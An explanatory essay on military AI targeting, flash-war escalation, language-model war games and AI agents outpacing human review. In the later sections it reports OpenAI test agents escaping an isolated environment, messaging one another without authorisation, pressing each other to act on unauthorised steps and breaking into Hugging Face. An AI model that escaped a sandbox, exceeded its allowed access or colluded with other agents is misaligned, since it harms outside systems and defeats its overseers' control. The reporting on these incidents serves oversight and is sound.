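Makers and armies also let some drones do less on their own than they could. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each attack. Automation of this kind dates back to at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

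### A thousand targets in a day

AI also helps armies choose what to attack. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces identified nearly a thousand targets with help from a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in RTVI's Russian-language *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, or what they looked at.

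Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, which a large military can staff. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all of them in under six hours. Most buildings can be checked over a day or more, so the problem is usually too few reviewers, and adding more would solve it. Time is too short only for targets that move, such as missile launchers.

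In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, during the war in Gaza, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources were unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military said its analysts had to verify each target independently. If his sources were right, a person approved every strike but did almost nothing to check whether the system had picked the right man.

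In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, who commands a US Army battalion, and two co-authors imagine software that warns of Russian tanks crossing into NATO territory and lists possible responses. In their scenario, commanders have only minutes and cannot verify the warning, so their judgment might shrink to "a procedural step".

US doctrine has begun to anticipate a smaller role for people. In April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that describes current practice as a human in the loop and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance adds that fast future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which is a tentative answer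 to Work's question. It also warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

More software could also improve human checks. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software would automatically compare proposed targets with public maps and send any near a school to a person for a second look. The Pentagon had recently opened an investigation into a strike that hit a school beside an Iranian naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg's story does not say whether AI played any part in that strike.

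### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator picks a target or a specific group of targets | Depends on the weapon |
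| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch and stop it |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Nothing further is required |

Under the directive, the people who command or operate a weapon in any category must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

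The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, appears nowhere in the Pentagon's policy. Under the 2012 edition, building such a weapon required passing a demanding review by senior officials unless the weapon was exempt, as cyber weapons were. The 2023 edition added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could waive the review and that the directive did not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

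Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes ago. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The directive's definitions do not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they may, the commander has approved a search for tanks that nobody has confirmed are the ones he chose.

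The directive also regulates only weapons, so it does not cover software that produces a list of a thousand targets for pilots to attack with ordinary bombs.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new edition had appeared by the end of the month.

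Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey that the GAO, Congress's auditors, published in October 2026. The survey covered officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

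### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits. Anthropic provided its AI for use on the Pentagon's classified networks but insisted that it was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. In February 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over this and other restrictions.

The two sides' stated positions were close, since the Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but they disagreed about who may rule out a future use. The June memorandum resolved this in the government's favour by ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

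One company's refusal is a weak safeguard if a competitor will accept the work. Anthropic is worse off for refusing, and the Pentagon can get a similar system elsewhere. The incentives resemble those of traders who would all prefer a slower market but would lose money if they slowed down alone.

### Whether rivals have to follow

The second premise has influential supporters, including Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command are increasingly essential to military strength.

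But calls for speed in war can refer to buying equipment as well as to firing weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He meant the process of buying equipment. He had learned from Ukraine that armies need to redesign drones quickly as the enemy adapts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December the Pentagon was setting near-term deadlines for the command. An army can buy and redesign equipment faster than its enemy while people still approve every shot.

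Scharre makes a similar distinction. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race because countries were spending too little on it. He saw a competition to adopt a general technology, and a danger that armies would skimp on testing. He has told 80,000 Hours that he still fears an "arms race in speed", which would not show up in budgets because shortening a decision can cost very little.

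A country can also respond to a rival's speed in more than one way. If an army spreads out its forces and protects them well enough to survive the first shots, it has less need to shoot first. Submarines gave nuclear forces this kind of protection. Scharre himself argues that if another country automated nuclear launch, that would be no reason for the United States to copy a bad idea. The premise is strongest where the first shot decides the outcome and no such protection exists.

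### How machines might provoke each other

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* retells a harmless example of the third premise, involving two Amazon booksellers in 2011. One seller's program set its price for a textbook on flies at 1.27059 times the other's, while the second program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach the book's eventual price of $23.6 million in about 52 rounds.

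The article describes a hypothetical version of the same loop between two countries whose computers automatically hack back. Country A breaks into B's network to steal information. B's system traces the attack and damages A's network. A's system treats this as an attack and strikes back, and each round brings in new networks. If people in B notice and switch their system off, A's keeps attacking, so neither side wants to stop first.

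Cyber conflict is the most plausible route to a flash war. Attack and defence both happen at computer speed, and Scharre expects people to lose control much sooner than on land or at sea. The 2012 directive also exempted cyber operations. But a cycle of automatic retaliation can occur only if both governments have let their systems retaliate without approval, and hacking back was not US policy when the article appeared in 2015.

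On land and at sea, the third premise rests mostly on analogy. Nobody has seen two large automated forces fight, and their builders can't test them against each other because each side keeps its software secret. Scharre thinks automation would have made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous. A commander can tell a crew to defend itself but not start a war, and the crew will more or less understand. He doubts that a machine would reliably follow such an instruction.

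### Language models in war games

Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested part of this argument in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by having language models act as governments. Each simulation had eight invented countries, all played by the same model. On each of 14 turns, a country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from waiting or sending a message to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

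Those models are long out of date, but tests of newer ones have not removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

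People also escalate in war games, so the models' results should be compared with theirs. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave an invented US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

None of these experiments is close to how governments say they will use AI. The models played heads of state, whereas armies want software that ranks options for an officer. The models also had only the information in the prompt, and their decisions had no real consequences. The results are most relevant to advice, because an officer with two minutes to choose from such a model's list of options might see a list that favours force. They do not test the speed of a flash war, because the games were turn-based and the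 models had no time limit.

### How long fighting takes

Scharre himself supplies the best objection to his argument, which is that software does not make missiles fly or tanks drive much faster. He gives rough times for a future war between heavily automated forces:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a country's digital systems | Seconds to minutes |
| Flight of a missile, depending on range | About 20 minutes |
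| Exchange of missile salvos | Several hours, perhaps ten |
| Ground invasion | Days to weeks |

In the lower three rows, a leader has time to decide whether to widen the war, even if nobody has time to approve each shot. An automated front line could therefore kill many people by mistake in an hour without the war spreading to a second country. That hour could also leave the leader with much worse options, since a government that has just lost a fleet may not want to stop.

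Leaders also have reasons to keep such decisions for themselves. A president who lets software widen a war gives up the most important power of the office, and nuclear states have kept the launch decision with people. Scharre reports that senior US officers commonly say they want humans in control, but he adds that the choice will ultimately depend on what works in battle. But Eisenhower's secret instructions to his commanders show that a leader may hand over authority in advance if he fears losing contact with them.

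Scharre does not expect large-scale automated warfare soon. He foresees limited use of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, small swarms in 15 to 20, and something like a machine-speed war in 30 or 40. Forecasts that far ahead are guesses, but on this timeline a flash war is a possible long-term result of present choices, though it may come much sooner in cyberspace.

### What could stop both sides

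The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. Enemies have no common authority like the one behind US trading halts, so they would have to create a substitute. Proposals for a substitute differ in how much trust they require.

A government can set **limits inside its own systems** without an agreement with the other side. It can confine a drone to a set area and period, cap the number of shots before a person must renew permission, or forbid attacks on certain targets. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. In the hacking example, if A's system may strike back only once without approval, the loop ends after one exchange, whatever B has programmed. B can keep attacking, but a person in A decides whether to strike back again.

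Such limits work only if commanders leave them in place during a crisis, when they will most want to lift them. An enemy who learns of a cap on shots could also send cheap decoys to use up the permitted shots. Even so, a government that thinks its limits are wise can keep them without checking what its rival does.

**An automatic pause for both sides** would be the closest equivalent to a trading halt in financial markets. Brown and his co-authors propose an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require all military AI systems to pause or scale back attacks when the metric rose too fast, but their sensors would keep working.

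Such a pause needs a number that both enemies accept during a battle. One company calculates the S&P 500 from public prices, but armies hide their strength and lie about their losses. Brown and his co-authors admit that a pause could also favour aggressors. Suppose it begins at 200 strikes an hour, and an attacker seizes an island with 150 strikes. The defender's counterattack takes the total past 200, and the pause leaves the attacker holding the island. They would refine the measure and accept some local defeats to avoid a larger war, but a country that might lose the island is unlikely to sign such an agreement. They cite the inspection of chemical weapons as a precedent, but software is much harder to inspect.

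**Rules for encounters** would be a more modest step. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. A similar agreement for drones could set minimum distances, require a signal that shows when no person is in control, and forbid uncrewed vessels from firing first. Each side could check most of this by watching the other's drones, without inspecting their software. The rules would help in peacetime and at the start of a crisis, but would probably lapse once a war began.

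Wider talks are moving slowly. According to The Washington Post's sources, American and Russian diplomats got a UN draft changed in September 2026 so that it no longer required a person to check AI-chosen targets before a strike. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November gave governments two years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that plan, and the conference decides by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

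On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the White House announced a channel between the two governments for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence". The Chinese text says "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

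In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious AI incidents. Otherwise it might not know about an incident in time to warn the other government. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report through the channel, and assign technical staff to handle it. Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

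A call of this kind could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if that government believes the caller and the caller can switch off the system at fault. But officials must first find out what their own software has done. If that takes an hour, they can still interrupt an exchange of missiles that lasts several hours, but two networks that hack each other automatically would have finished before the call began.

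## AI agents that work faster than people can review

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no approval between steps. In July 2026 agents broke into another company's computers inside the United States. The incident was similar to Triolo's example, except that his was between countries. Agents also write most of the new code at some software companies, and researchers are testing how agents would trade. People can lose control of such work because they have too little time for each decision (latency) or too many decisions to check (throughput).

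### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

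The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, AI had written about 90% of them. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues link AI use to a smaller increase, by a factor of 1.46. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

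The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

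The reviewers' work increased, which these percentages do not show. There were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. Based on the shares in the table, people wrote comments on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, while 11 of the 100 and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

Pull requests can wait, so no deadline forced anyone to skip these reviews. At the worst point, one in ten of the merged changes that received human review comments took more than about 114 hours from when work was first saved to the merge. The company shortened the overall wait by sending more changes to AI reviewers and automatic approval instead of human reviewers.

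The agents produce changes faster than people can review them, and management set that pace. The company increased its spending on one AI tool from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so it was willing to pay for more code. It could also have paid for more review, or set a target for it. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

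### What the flat rates show

Despite this, the usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If a program or a hurried colleague approves changes more readily, the rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Reverts are better evidence because people make them after a merge, when faults have had time to appear. He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also more likely to add a feature there, by almost the same margin. Together these results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

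The revert figures cannot rule out a slower decline in code quality. Developers revert only the faults they notice, and fewer people were now reading the code. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice half of them. They revert 20 changes, or 2%. If 80 are faulty but developers notice only a quarter, they still revert 20. The researchers had no records of outages or customer complaints that might reveal such a decline. Even if the share of faulty changes was constant, three times as many changes would bring three times as many faults.

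Evidence from other projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although developers merged the agents' requests faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Both findings can be true if reviewers closely examine the AI-written code they open but leave more of it unopened. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, even as reviews with comments became rarer overall.

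### The AI companies' own code

Competition to release the next model gives AI companies another reason to review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with its model Claude.

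A company that reviews everything its AI agents produce may finish its next model later than a rival that doesn't. The two are competing on speed, but over weeks or months. More reviewers would help, because there are still hours to review each change, but they would cost money and delay the release.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help, as in an oral examination. If nobody could explain a piece, its development would stop until somebody could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release.

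Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything. Suppose a company produces 1,000 pieces of work a month and nobody understands 100 of them. Auditors who examine 30 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 100, but a 97% chance of missing any particular dangerous change. Sampling is therefore better for detecting widespread bad habits than for catching a rare change that could cause a catastrophe. The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and his co-authors know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes human understanding of the work a condition for continuing.

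### Traders that think alike

Language models respond far too slowly to compete for trades decided in microseconds. The main worry about using them in financial markets is that many will make the same mistake at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises warnings from regulators and economists that shared models and data could make trading programs act alike, and that AI could amplify market swings.

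Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the risk in a formula. If N traders make errors of equal variance σ², and any two traders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

**variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

Only the first part shrinks as more traders join, because independent errors cancel out. With σ² = 1 and no correlation, the average error of 100 traders has a variance of 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505, about the same as for two independent traders.

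To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 invented trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. The remainders were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. About half of a single model's variance would remain however many traders were added. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so the link with capability needs testing on more models.

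They then simulated a market in a single stock over 100 rounds, gradually replacing traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The price followed the stock's true value more closely as the proportion of models grew. The result reversed when every model read the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% did when the comments were misleading.

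This was a harsh test because the comments told the models to trade on the lower value, and the simulation had no informed investor who could profit by buying the underpriced share. The simulation also ran in rounds, so it cannot show whether people could have stepped in before prices collapsed.

By contrast, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models herded less than finance professionals. The models repeated a test that researchers had first run on the professionals. Each participant received a private clue and could also see what others had done. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They fell into chains of copying in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

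The two results are compatible because Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy one another, while Ross and colleagues tested whether they respond alike to the same information. Models that don't copy one another can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Rules against copying would not help with that, but using different models and sources might. Using different models would help less if capable models from different companies already resemble one another.

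Other claims rest on theory. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how long a profitable investment signal lasts once many funds use AI to find it:

**half-life = 0.693 / (natural decay + decay caused by AI)**

With a natural decay rate of 0.012 a month, the signal loses half its value in about 58 months. If AI adds 0.027 to that rate, the half-life drops to 18 months. Funds then have to spend more on AI to keep up, as high-frequency firms did with faster cables. But the "empirical validation" consists of simulations calibrated to real filings, so the 18 months comes from the model and nobody has measured it in a market. A person would also have ample time to judge a signal that lasts for months.

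*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, says only that flash crashes are "mechanistically plausible" when fast agents interact. If one occurred, the trading halts that stop other programs would also stop these agents. But none of the academic designs rated in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* includes the controls that market rules require.

Aldridge reviews experiments that give some reason to focus on such rules. Gode and Sunder found in 1993 that programs bidding at random, but barred from trading at a loss, traded almost as efficiently as people did. This suggests that most of the efficiency came from the rules rather than from the traders' intelligence.

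### Ten days in July

The case with the best-documented timing is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet, and had reduced the safeguards for the tests. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

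| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents cause an outage, staff repair the system, and agents regain internet access |
| 9 July | Agents begin to enter outside services |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
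| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came ten days after the first entry into an outside service and about seven weeks after its own staff first saw warning signs. A person can halt a test in far less time. But the team's observations in May had not made the danger clear to the people who handled the outage in July, and they treated the outage as a narrower security problem.

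The agents were also not especially fast by the standards of trading. They took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That is about three a minute over the four days from 9 to 13 July. A person could not have read them all as they happened, but an automatic alarm could have picked out the few that mattered.

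During the attack, though, agents could press one another to decide within minutes. When one paused because an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes. A supervisor could have intervened in that exchange only if they were already watching.

Hugging Face could shut the intruding agents out of its own systems, but it did not know whose they were and so could not ask anyone to switch them off. OpenAI, which could have done so, did not know what its agents were doing. According to a Reuters account in CTech, the companies did not communicate about the attack until around 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

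According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to help detect the intrusion and to analyse the record of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI is also spending more on automatic monitoring and wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Its staff began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, so faster detection would have helped more than a better way to shut them down. Knight Capital, by contrast, had no clear rule for disconnecting its router.

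Most of what is known about the delay comes from OpenAI. It commissioned two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but limited them to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period excludes the missed signs in May and the six days between the end of the intrusion and the alert.

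### Pauses by one company at a time

After these incidents, companies paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses in detail. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
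|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

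OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI then shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

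Rivals kept releasing models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause. These dates show that OpenAI's pauses did not halt the industry, but they do not prove that rivals were training at full speed, because companies finish most of a model's training before they release it.

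A company that stops alone risks falling behind, and Anthropic had already changed its policy for that reason. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition reduces what Anthropic would lose by pausing, but it also makes a pause less likely when the race is close, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic's narrower pause in August shows that a company can still stop particular risky work while continuing to compete.

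### Agreements without a common stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

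The companies thus agreed most readily to evaluators, the measure that burdens them least. Evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises, which any joint pause would require, but they do not slow anyone down. A joint pause would also need a trigger. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their AI does, yet neither has proposed a level at which the figures would lead to limits.

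On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no one can use it to make a company stop a training run. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. No Chinese developer signed the accord.
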